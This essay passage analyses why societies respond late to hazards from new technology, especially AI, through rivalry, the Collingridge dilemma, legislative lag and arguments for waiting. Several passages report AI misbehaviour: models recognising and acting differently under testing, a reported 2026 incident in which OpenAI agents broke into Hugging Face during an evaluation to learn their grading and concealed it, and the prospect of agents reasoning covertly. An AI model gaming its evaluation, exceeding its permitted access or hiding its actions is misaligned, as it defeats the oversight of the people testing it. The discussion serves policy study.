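Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone on their own judgement. The ten laboratories could apply it by releasing the model only if at least six of them thought it safe. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of a wrong release would fall to about 1 in 7,000.

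Such a rule would also block good ideas that most people wrongly reject. If the model were safe and useful, but each of the ten laboratories had only a 10% chance of realising this, there would still be a 65% chance that at least one would release it if they acted freely. The six-vote rule would almost always prevent the release. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that the three philosophers concede that history does not clearly support their principle. The principle makes most sense for steps that nobody can undo, because a good idea that a group turns down today can usually be tried later.

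### Is the AI race real?

This view assumes that the rivals really are competing. But people can be wrong about that, and some benefit from saying they are in a race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2017) distinguishes the dangers of talking about an AI race from the dangers of having one.

In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China does not appear to be racing to AGI. They report that most of its influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, and that its leaders have not made AGI a national priority. The government mainly wants to spread AI through the economy. They think the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation at home.

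Transformer's 2026 article reports that China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI, and that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state project would probably require. The article isn't independent support, since its author wrote a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh. It also describes how American companies and investors have used the story. In 2024, for example, a website funded by Andreessen's investment firm opposed a Californian bill on AI safety testing by warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly argues that talk of an arms race has encouraged deregulation in the United States.

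The evidence about China is mixed. The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, though Chinese companies have far less money for it than American ones. Published plans are also weak evidence about secret projects, and a government can change its priorities within a year.

Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right about China, the race they describe among American companies is real. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two equal players and uses the United States and China as its example, but the theory applies to any such rivals. Who the rivals are matters more for the remedy, because if they are all American companies, a single government could make them all slow down without a treaty.

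A false story that rivals are racing can also cause them to race. In the assurance game above, a developer rushes whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to rush, even if the rival had planned to be careful. Suppose American officials think there is only a 40% chance that China will hold back. They rush, Chinese officials see this and rush as well, and the Americans conclude that they had been right. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence and urge the United States not to provoke it.

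China's behavior matters to the American decision about whether to race only if the two countries are in something like an assurance game, where each does best to be careful if the other is. In a prisoner's dilemma, the United States would do better to race even if China were careful. So anyone who says that America must race because China is racing should be willing to slow down given good evidence that China is not racing.

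## The view that institutions are too slow

People who blame slow institutions think societies respond late because governments know too little about a hazard or cannot act on it fast enough. Even a country with patient voters, honest politicians and no rivals could respond late. Its officials might not discover the danger until everyone depended on the technology, or they might discover it early and then need four years to pass a law.

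### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, made the best-known argument for this view in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that the argument starts from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects. People must know what the effects are or will be, and they must be able to change the technology. Collingridge thought these conditions seldom hold at the same time.

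People can easily change a new technology, but they don't yet know enough about its social effects to justify doing so. This is the information problem. Once they can see the effects, they face a power problem, because "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the trouble with air pollution or leaded petrol. Such changes are hard now that the harms are obvious.

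The information problem is more serious than ordinary uncertainty. The earlier test for prevention multiplied the size of a loss by the amount a measure would cut its probability. Nobody in 1908 could have used that test on leaded petrol, because they would have needed a probability for something no one had thought of. Collingridge called this deciding under ignorance, and he believed that no statistical method, however clever, could solve it.

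The power problem arises because other things come to depend on the technology. Once people have cars, they move to suburbs without railways, shops follow them, and employers assume that staff can drive. Changing the car then means changing these too. People also gain a stake in keeping things as they are. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that by the time regulators understand a risk, the technology usually has supporters who will fight to keep it.

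Collingridge described several other obstacles to changing course. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling say that later writers have neglected them. Competing firms or countries may all try to perfect the same design and stop looking for alternatives. Experts may defend a technology against criticism, or a few of them may dominate a field. In the 1930s, for example, the findings of the leading authority on environmental lead determined a safe exposure limit that turned out to be wrong. Large projects with long lead times and specialised infrastructure are also slow and expensive to correct.

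Planners can entrench a technology by trying to be careful. Collingridge called one version of this the hedging circle. Energy planners who fear shortages forecast high growth in demand and build power stations to meet it. Consumers get used to plentiful electricity and consume more, so the forecast appears to have been right, and the planners build again.

Some AI systems may become hard to control much faster than cars did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, after they release it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can still change or withdraw it, but this becomes more disruptive as hospitals, banks and schools build services on the model.

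### Keeping decisions correctable

Collingridge thought that trying to improve prediction was futile, so he concentrated on the power problem. He advised making decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and then undo it at little cost. He recommended keeping several options open, preferring many small units to a few large ones, avoiding designs with high fixed costs, and continuing to look for mistakes after a technology has become familiar.

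Suppose a region expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new power. It could build one large station for 2 billion, or twenty small ones for 150 million each, 3 billion in all. If demand turns out to be half the forecast, the region can stop after ten small stations, having spent 1.5 billion instead of 2 billion. But if the forecast is right, the small stations cost an extra billion.

On these figures, choosing small stations saves 0.5 billion if the forecast is wrong and wastes 1 billion if it is right. They are cheaper on average only if the forecast is more than two-thirds likely to be wrong. Collingridge accepted that flexibility is usually expensive, but he could not easily explain how anyone should decide how much of it to pay for, since he denied that people could know the probabilities.

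This is Croy's main objection. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, any more than they could have predicted the pollution itself. Mistakes may also turn out to be trivial, in which case paying heavily to be able to correct them is a waste. Croy's more modest advice is to develop several approaches while knowledge is scarce and make sure that at least some are easy to reverse. He also thinks that most technologies are neither completely unknown nor completely entrenched, and that people can often predict some of their effects. That seems right, and it means the problem Collingridge described is difficult but not inescapable.

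Experience since 1980 supports the milder version of this view. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the United States and other industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well. New machines often cause harm in familiar ways, so a regulator who understands soot can predict the effects of soot from a new engine without waiting decades. Aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyse, but a fairly small number of competent organisations run them and can build in several layers of protection.

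Nuclear power was one of Collingridge's leading examples of a technology that defies control. The article instead counts it as a success, comparing about 4,000 projected radiation deaths from Chernobyl with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal power in 2010 alone. Other estimates for Chernobyl are considerably higher, which makes the comparison less clear-cut, but nuclear power has clearly done less harm than many people feared in the 1970s.

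The same article lists risks that societies have handled worse. Some involve a newly discovered way of causing harm, some depend on how people respond to an invention, and some come from broad capabilities that are hard to define. General-purpose AI seems to fit all three categories. Even the successes often began with a delay. For example, countries allowed millions of polluting cars onto the road before controlling their emissions. Catching up works only if the damage is still reversible when the controls arrive.

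### When law is slower than technology

A government could understand a new technology perfectly and still fall behind it. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), the law professor Gary Marchant describes this "pacing problem", in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Legislatures deadlock, agencies take years to revise their rules, and courts decide cases long after the events. As a result, some technologies fall under outdated rules and others under none.

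Marchant also mentions a difficulty that has less to do with speed. Regulators have traditionally asked whether a product is safe and effective, but new technologies raise other issues, such as privacy and autonomy, that an agency may have no authority to consider.

Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, treats the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma as one problem of timing. The two overlap but can occur separately. Better foresight would not help a parliament that already knows what to do but needs three years to do it. If a parliament doesn't understand a technology, being able to legislate in a month might only lead it to make mistakes sooner. Demos Helsinki proposes that developers and regulators start working together early and keep testing what they have agreed, which could help with both problems.

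The danger in the earlier example, which grew sixteenfold while a legislature spent two years on a law, follows a simple formula. Let L be the response lag, the time from the first usable warning to a measure that takes effect, and let T be the hazard's doubling time. The hazard doubles L/T times during the lag, so it grows by a factor of

2^(L/T)

If an institution takes 36 months to respond to a hazard that doubles every 12 months, the hazard doubles three times in that period and becomes 8 times as large. If the hazard doubles every 4 months, it doubles nine times and becomes 512 times as large.

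| Response lag | Growth if it doubles every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4-fold | 2-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 4-fold | 8-fold |
| 36 months | 8-fold | 64-fold | 512-fold |
| 60 months | 32-fold | 1,024-fold | 32,768-fold |

A government that could cope with eightfold growth has three doubling times to act. That is three years for the slowest hazard in the table and one year for the fastest. The government can gain time by noticing the danger sooner or legislating faster, and each doubling time it gains halves the hazard it will face.

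The formula assumes that growth continues at the same rate, which it often doesn't. It also ignores improvements in protection. If a hazard doubles every six months and the defences against it double every twelve, then in three years the hazard grows 64-fold and the defences grow 8-fold. The hazard still outgrows the defences, but by a factor of 8 rather than 64.

### How far AI moved while Europe wrote a law

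The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provides one measure of how much AI changed in the meantime. It estimates how long skilled people need for various tasks, then finds the task length that a model succeeds at half the time. In "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026), METR reported that this length had doubled every 196.5 days over the long run. About 1,200 days passed between the Act's proposal and its entry into force, enough for six doublings, or about 64-fold growth.

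OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The original draft contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, so negotiators had to add them while the technology was changing.

Most of the Act still did not apply in August 2024. Companies were supposed to meet many of its duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. At METR's long-run rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow more than fivefold in the sixteen months added to the August 2026 deadline.

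A model that can handle tasks 64 times as long is not therefore 64 times as dangerous. The harm done by a biased hiring program, for example, depends little on the length of the tasks it can complete. Other dangers might stay close to zero until a model could perform one crucial task, and then rise suddenly.

METR also warns that its tasks come mostly from software work and have clear goals that a computer can check, whereas real jobs are usually messier. A model with a two-hour score cannot do everything a professional does in two hours, and succeeding half the time is not good enough for many purposes. In May 2026, METR added that its current tasks could not reliably measure lengths above 16 hours. The 64-fold figure therefore measures growth in one ability and cannot be used to work out how much riskier AI became.

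The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites doubling times of four to seven months for the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete. If another law took as long as the AI Act, that length would grow about 50-fold at the slower rate and about 900-fold at the faster one.

The postponement counts against the view that European institutions cannot move fast. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it became law about eight months later. Delaying a duty is easier than creating one, but the speed suggests that a legislature's pace depends partly on how much its members want the result. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, which suggests that slow institutions were part of the problem. Dozens of European companies had also asked for a delay and warned about competitiveness,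 which is closer to the rivalry view.

### Why governments take so long

Part of the delay comes before anyone drafts a law, because people are bad at judging rapid growth. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is roughly 2.7 times the one before, and five steps later the series passes 20,000. When Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend series of this kind in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give an answer below 10% of the correct one. The error grew when the series rose faster, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not improve the answers.

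Joris Lammers and colleagues got a more hopeful result in three studies of Americans in late March 2020, while Covid-19 was spreading quickly. In the first, participants tended to see the growth in infections as a straight line. In the other two, the researchers told some participants how to avoid this mistake. Those participants expected faster growth and were more willing to support social distancing as a result. The instructions or the task may explain why this result differs from that of the 1975 study, but it suggests that people can sometimes correct the bias.

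Straight-line forecasts do much more harm when a hazard grows quickly. Suppose a danger doubles every year and has grown from 1 to 2 in the past year. Someone who expects it to keep adding 1 a year will predict 5 in three years, but it will reach 16. If it instead doubles every four months, it will have grown from 1 to 8 in the past year. Adding 7 a year gives a three-year forecast of 29, but the true figure is 4,096. Either error would leave an official unprepared, and the second is so large that they might not think the problem worth discussing.

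Governments have analysts who can calculate a growth rate, so these experiments with ordinary people don't prove that ministers make the same error. But ministers answer to voters who may make it, and they have many other demands on their attention besides an analyst's chart.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones built their theory of policy change around the competition among problems for political attention. A society has thousands of problems, but its top politicians can seriously discuss only a few at once. They leave the rest to specialists, such as committee members, agency officials and interest groups, who tend to share a view of the subject and make small adjustments to existing policy. A problem can therefore grow for years without much response. Then something draws wider attention to it, new people get involved and describe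 it differently, and policy changes a great deal in a short time.

In later work on American government budgets, Jones and Baumgartner found the pattern this theory predicts. Most yearly changes in spending were very small, but very large changes were more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

If a legislature reconsidered a subject once every ten years, a danger that appeared at a random time would exist for five years on average before anyone began drafting a law. A danger that doubled every year would grow to 32 times its original size in five years. The actual intervals are irregular, and a scandal or disaster can shorten them, but a legislature that waits for a disaster acts only after people have been harmed.

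Limited attention also weakens Collingridge's remedy, because a bad decision that is technically easy to correct will stand if nobody revisits it. Politicians who have just passed a large law usually want to work on something else. The EU did revisit the AI Act within two years, but it did so to postpone duties, which left the law's high-risk rules even further behind the technology.

### Evidence that arrives late

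Two international reports in 2026 applied these ideas to AI. Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on advice from more than 100 experts, describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or even harmful rules, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. They note that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, but major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and carry out.

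The United Nations panel, which the General Assembly established in 2025, emphasizes the danger of waiting more strongly. It warns that by the time governments have the evidence they need, it may be too late to act on it. The agreement between the reports counts for less because Yoshua Bengio chaired one and co-chaired the other.

Collingridge thought that nobody could know a new technology's effects early on, but both reports describe how some people know much more than others about frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that the leading companies use internal models more capable than those they release, and that they keep much of what they know about training and safety problems to themselves. The UN panel adds that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. Requiring companies to disclose more could therefore solve some of the information problem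 without any new science.

Waiting may not produce good evidence either. Models now sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. Tests also go out of date quickly. According to the UN panel, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in sixteen months. Once several models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer show which is most capable. Researchers must then build a harder one, which takes time and money, while developers are already training the next model.

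Both reports describe problems besides slowness. Bengio and colleagues also discuss companies that must choose between releasing a model quickly and testing it thoroughly, which is the problem the rivalry view describes. But they do find that many institutions lack technical expertise, and the UN panel says the same about most governments in advanced economies. A law that let such a government act within a week would not help much if nobody on its staff could tell when to use it.

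At the launch of the panel's report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). He also said, "We can no longer say we did not know." The panel was more cautious in its findings, which include a long list of things that nobody can yet measure. Governments now know that AI could be dangerous, but they would need to know much more to write a good rule about a particular model.

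## The view that waiting and correcting is wise

If nobody can yet write a good rule about a new technology, a government may do best to wait. A legislature that leaves a technology alone for five years can be acting sensibly, even if it looks negligent, because experience can show which of the feared harms are real. Defenders of waiting add that societies also overreact to small dangers, and that rules passed in a panic can last for decades.

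### Learning from small failures

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued for this view at length in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. He thought modern societies relied far too much on anticipation.

Wildavsky objected above all to the demand that nobody try anything new until it is proven safe. People mostly discover what is dangerous by trying things, so a society that forbids the trials loses the knowledge that would have made it safer. Danger and safety often come from the same activity. Jogging, one of his examples, raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it overall, so an official who counted only the deaths during runs would ban it.

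Suppose a government knows of twenty possible dangers and expects one of them to occur, but can't tell which. Guarding against each one costs 1 billion, so full protection costs 20 billion. It could instead spend 6 billion on hospitals, emergency services and engineers, which would cut the damage from any of the dangers by two-thirds. If the danger would do 15 billion of damage, the second plan costs 11 billion: 6 billion in spending and 5 billion in remaining damage. It would also help against a danger that nobody had listed. But if the danger would do 150 billion of damage, the second plan costs 56 billion, and guarding against all twenty is much cheaper.

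Wildavsky accepted anticipation where people can predict a danger and know what to do about it. He also argued that richer societies tend to be safer, so a rule that slows growth may cause deaths that nobody connects with the rule. This is a fair argument against expensive rules with small benefits, but a weaker one against a rule that would prevent a disaster, since disasters also make people poorer.

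### When precaution points both ways

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). In its strong form, this principle tells governments to act against a possible harm even when the evidence for it is uncertain. His main objection is that it gives no guidance, because there are risks on every side. For example, it forbids a drug regulator from demanding more trials, because patients may die waiting for good drugs, and also from approving drugs without those trials, because some harmful ones will reach the market.

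Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They fear dangers that come easily to mind, such as those behind a recent accident. When an outcome frightens them enough, they may also pay little attention to how unlikely it is.

He makes an exception when a course of action could end in catastrophe and nobody can put a probability on it. He thinks it can then be reasonable to choose the course whose worst outcome is least bad. Governments should still consider what the precaution costs and whether it creates a catastrophic risk of its own. Avoiding the worst outcome would be an absurd rule for everyday risks, because nobody would ever cross a road.

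In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran described how public alarm can reinforce itself. People who know little about a risk rely on what others seem to believe, and people who have doubts may keep quiet to avoid looking callous. Each expression of fear makes the danger seem more real to the next person. Activists, companies and officials who understand this can start such a cascade deliberately. One of Kuran and Sunstein's main cases is Love Canal, an American neighbourhood beside an old chemical dump. They think alarm there went well beyond the evidence of harm and helped bring about Superfund, an expensive national clean-up programme.

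Reasonable people can get caught up in this. Suppose that a factory is safe and that residents take turns saying in public whether they think it is dangerous. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer two times in three, and gives it the same weight as the evidence each earlier speaker seemed to have. If the first two speakers both have misleading evidence, the third will call the factory dangerous even if her own evidence suggests it is safe, because she is outnumbered two to one. Everyone after her will also call it dangerous, whatever their own evidence suggests.

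The first two speakers are both wrong one time in nine and both right four times in nine. Otherwise their answers cancel out, and the next two speakers start from the same position as the first two. The residents therefore end up agreeing on the wrong answer one time in five, whereas a secret ballot of a hundred of them would almost always give the right one.

But by the same arithmetic, if the factory were dangerous, the residents would wrongly agree one time in five that it was safe. Cascades are a good explanation of how a society can overreact, but they don't show that it overreacts more often than it ignores real dangers.

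### Rules made in a hurry

The policy analyst Adam Thierer generalized arguments like these in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thinks people should normally be free to try new technologies without asking permission, and that governments should deal with problems as they arise. He reserves precaution for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. A 20% chance of catastrophe might not meet that standard, although most people would refuse to board a plane with a far smaller chance of crashing.

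Another argument for holding back is that new rules may serve the companies they regulate. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) finds a recurring cycle in the history of inventions from the printing press to ChatGPT: people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. He argues that organised interests shape the resulting laws, and that in technology these are usually the largest companies. He draws on public choice theory, which applies economics to politics, and especially on the economist George Stigler's claim that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit.

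For example, a safety rule might cost every company 20 million a year. That is 0.1% of yearly revenue for a company with revenue of 20 billion, but half for one with revenue of 40 million. The large company might well support the rule, since it would remove a rival.

Such rules are also hard to correct. Dickinson points out that American agencies must follow so many procedures to make a rule that they often avoid revising old ones. He would rather rely on the general law of fraud, contract and negligence, which courts can apply to a new technology case by case. Gans, an economist, offers some support for acting after the event in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*. He finds that in many situations, making companies liable for harm works better than restricting them in advance, depending on how large the harm could be compared with the benefits. But a company worth 50 billion that causes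 500 billion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit will not make it careful enough.

These arguments can also count against waiting. The case for waiting depends on someone being able to correct mistakes later, but if agencies are too slow to revise an old rule, they may also be too slow to write a new one once the harm is clear. Interest groups can block rules as well as shape them, as the flood plain developers did in the earlier example. It is therefore reasonable to be suspicious of a rule that large companies support, and also of the lack of a rule they oppose.

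### When waiting is worth something

Whether trying a technology and correcting it later is wise depends mostly on whether people can undo the harm. Suppose a technology brings a gain of 10 with probability 0.8 and turns out to be harmful with probability 0.2. If people can stop using it as soon as they see the harm, they might lose only 5. The expected value of trying it is then

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7

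If the harm is irreversible and costs 100, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

The chance of harm is the same in both cases, so people who disagree about whether to try a new technology may agree about how likely it is to go wrong and differ only about what would happen if it did.

A society can also wait. The table compares three choices for harms of different sizes, assuming that a year's delay reduces the gain from 10 to 8.

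| Size of the harm | Try it now | Wait a year, find out whether it is harmful, and use it only if it is safe | Wait a year, learn nothing, and then try it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, reversible | 7 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| 30, irreversible | 2 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 100, irreversible | −12 | 6.4 | −13.6 |

When the harm is small, people should try the technology at once, because they lose less by stopping it later than by delaying it. When the harm is large, they should wait if they will learn something in the meantime, and never use the technology if they won't.

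In the middle row, trying the technology now is worth 2, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But waiting is worth 6.4 if it reveals the danger. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), a paper on whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore. A project can be worth more than it costs and still be worth delaying, because going ahead removes the chance to act on better information. This is true even for someone who isn't averse to risk.

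The extra value comes entirely from learning. In the right-hand column, where people learn nothing during the year, waiting is always worse than trying the technology now. A pause in AI development would therefore be worth much more if researchers used it to find out whether the systems were safe. Their tests would also have to be fairly reliable. With a harm of 100, a year of tests that never flagged a safe technology as harmful would have to detect a harmful one at least 68% of the time. Below that rate, a technology that passed would still be too risky to use. It is doubtful whether anyone can test AI that well while some models recognise that they are being tested.

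People who recommend waiting usually want governments to hold off making rules while the technology spreads. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning implies that governments should delay whichever step is harder to undo. That would mean delaying the law if a bad one would last for decades and people could easily stop using the technology, but delaying the technology if it could never be recalled and the law could be repealed next year. *Radical Optionality* applies similar thinking to AI and argues that governments should now build the ability to govern it, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about it.

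### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, worked out how quickly a society should adopt a technology when it can learn about the danger over time. In their model, each of many sectors of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur, in which the new technology turns out to have harmful uses. If it does, each sector using the technology has some chance of being unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, on the assumption that a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it.

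Every year without a disaster is evidence that one isn't coming. In the paper's example, people start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and that if it is, it will take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, they put the chance at about 8%, and after 40 years, at about 3%.

In the main version of the model, a sector should start using the new technology when

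extra output now > m × r × k × loss if trapped

m is the current probability that a disaster is coming, r is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and k is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The loss from being trapped includes all the future damage and the old technology's lost output. As m falls and the new technology improves, more sectors pass this test. The least dangerous sectors switch first and the most dangerous last, so gradual adoption is best. If every sector switched at once and the disaster came, many would be unable to switch back.

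The example has an old technology that improves by 2% a year, a discount rate of 4%, and damages of one to five times a sector's output. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back. The paper's formula gives these shares of sectors that should have adopted it if no disaster has happened by then:

| Years since the start | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
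|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

People should adopt a faster-improving technology more quickly at first than a slower-improving one, but more slowly after a while. This is because faster improvement raises the possible loss by more than it raises the gain from using the technology now. After 20 years, for example, the faster-improving technology offers about 3.4 times as much extra output per year as the slower one. But for a sector whose damages are three times its output, the loss from being trapped with it is about 7 times as large. Waiting a few years also matters less, because most of the benefit from a fast-improving technology lies far in the future and will still be there.

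The result reverses when damages are smaller than the technology's output, because even a trapped sector then produces more value than harm. In that case, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. So two people who agree that AI is improving quickly may reason correctly to opposite conclusions about whether to hold it back, because they have different beliefs about the harm.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are only illustrations. Nobody knows how large the damages from AI would be or how many sectors would get stuck, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress that their conclusions depend on such assumptions. The result is also exaggerated when a technology improves almost as fast as people discount the future, as the faster technology does here.

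A more serious limitation is that people in the model learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Wildavsky thought people learned mainly by trying things. If that is true of AI, a society that kept it out of use for 20 years might know little more about the danger at the end. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use could help people learn but could also raise the risk.

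In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies left to choose their own timing adopt the technology too soon because they bear only part of the damage from a disaster. The sectors where it would do the most harm to society may even adopt it first, if the companies in them would not suffer much. A government could improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a disaster seems unlikely enough.

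### Whether AI leaves time for correction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually even if nobody plans it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. New AI methods can appear suddenly, but companies must then build products with them, and people and organisations must change how they work. Factories got little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

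Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. They describe a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. They argue that organisations will give AI important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a dangerous system would fail early, when it could do little damage.

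They favour resilience over precaution, and recommend measures such as accident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They oppose attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few developers. They also think nobody can give a meaningful probability for an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model of how one would happen.

Sunstein's exception treats that kind of ignorance as a possible reason for precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a different conclusion because they think the precaution is dangerous too. Letting only a few companies or governments control AI might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power and leave society with fewer defences if something went wrong. If they are right, precaution gives reasons both for and against restricting AI, and the drug regulator faces the same problem.

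Critics doubt that society will have as much time as the essay suggests. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its rate of improvement is strictly limited. It also objects to giving speculative or non-immediate risks low priority.

The incidents of 2026 exposed another problem with relying on slow adoption. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, gained access to the internet during an evaluation. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, risks would come mainly from the use of AI rather than its development. But these agents were still being tested, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories could not have protected anyone.

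Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, accept much of this. They write that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do and call for more investment in methods of controlling agents. But they think the incidents support their view that dangerous behaviour will appear gradually, because the agents misbehaved when they were still far from able to do serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks, and the public reaction was fierce.

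Societies also have to pay for resilience before anything goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* that societies invest far too little in it. A 2019 report estimated that adequate pandemic preparation would cost most countries only 1 to 2 dollars per person a year. At least eleven high-level panels have addressed the subject since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of their recommendations. Political neglect can therefore undermine a policy of correcting mistakes as they appear, just as it can undermine a policy of preventing them.

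In a 1980 article against nuclear power, the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that trial and error requires people to have good reason to think that errors will be small, and to be able to recognise and correct them promptly. Wildavsky objected in his book that this demanded a guarantee nobody can have before trying. But the conditions are useful even when nobody can be certain they are met. A faulty hiring program that a company can switch off comes much closer to meeting them than a publicly downloadable AI model that nobody can recall.

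Speed makes both conditions harder to meet. A fast-growing harm can become large while people are still working out how to fix it, and one that spreads unnoticed has longer to grow. In the summer of 2026, investigators could reconstruct what the agents had done partly because the agents hid it badly. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that, with enough investment, methods of control can keep up with more capable agents. Many AI safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly. If they do, later failures could be larger and harder to see.

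## Whether impatience is the cause

If impatience makes societies respond late, we would expect people to refuse to pay for protection even when they understand that a harm is near, believe the protection will work and have no rival to fear. Nobody has tested exactly this on a whole country. The closest evidence comes from elections, surveys and laboratory games, and most of it suggests that people care more about the future than their governments' record implies.

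### What voters reward after a disaster

The best-known evidence that voters neglect the future is *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, in which Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal spending with presidential votes in American counties from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they separately added up spending on relief, including payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, including flood control and earthquake planning, in the three years before an election. They looked at whether the president's party did better where spending had risen, after allowing for each county's usual vote and national trends.

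Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but had no detectable response to spending on preparedness. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the party's vote share, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

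This was a bad bargain for the public. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in a single four-year election cycle. The protection lasts longer than that, and they put the dollar's total value at about $15 after allowing for wear and for the interest the money could have earned elsewhere. That is an average, and the next project would probably return less, since governments tend to do the most urgent work first.

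If the $7 arrived six years after the spending, only someone with an annual discount factor below about 0.72 would turn it down out of impatience alone. Few people are that impatient, and the study's tests also count against this explanation. Relief spent in the last year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years, and preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than longer ones. Healy and Malhotra still call voters myopic, but they mean that voters won't reward spending that comes before a disaster.

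Jacobs and Matthews, political scientists who later studied the same question, suggest that these tests found no effect of timing because they covered a difference of only about two years. That objection is fair if the harm is forty years away, but two years is about the right difference to study for a fast hazard.

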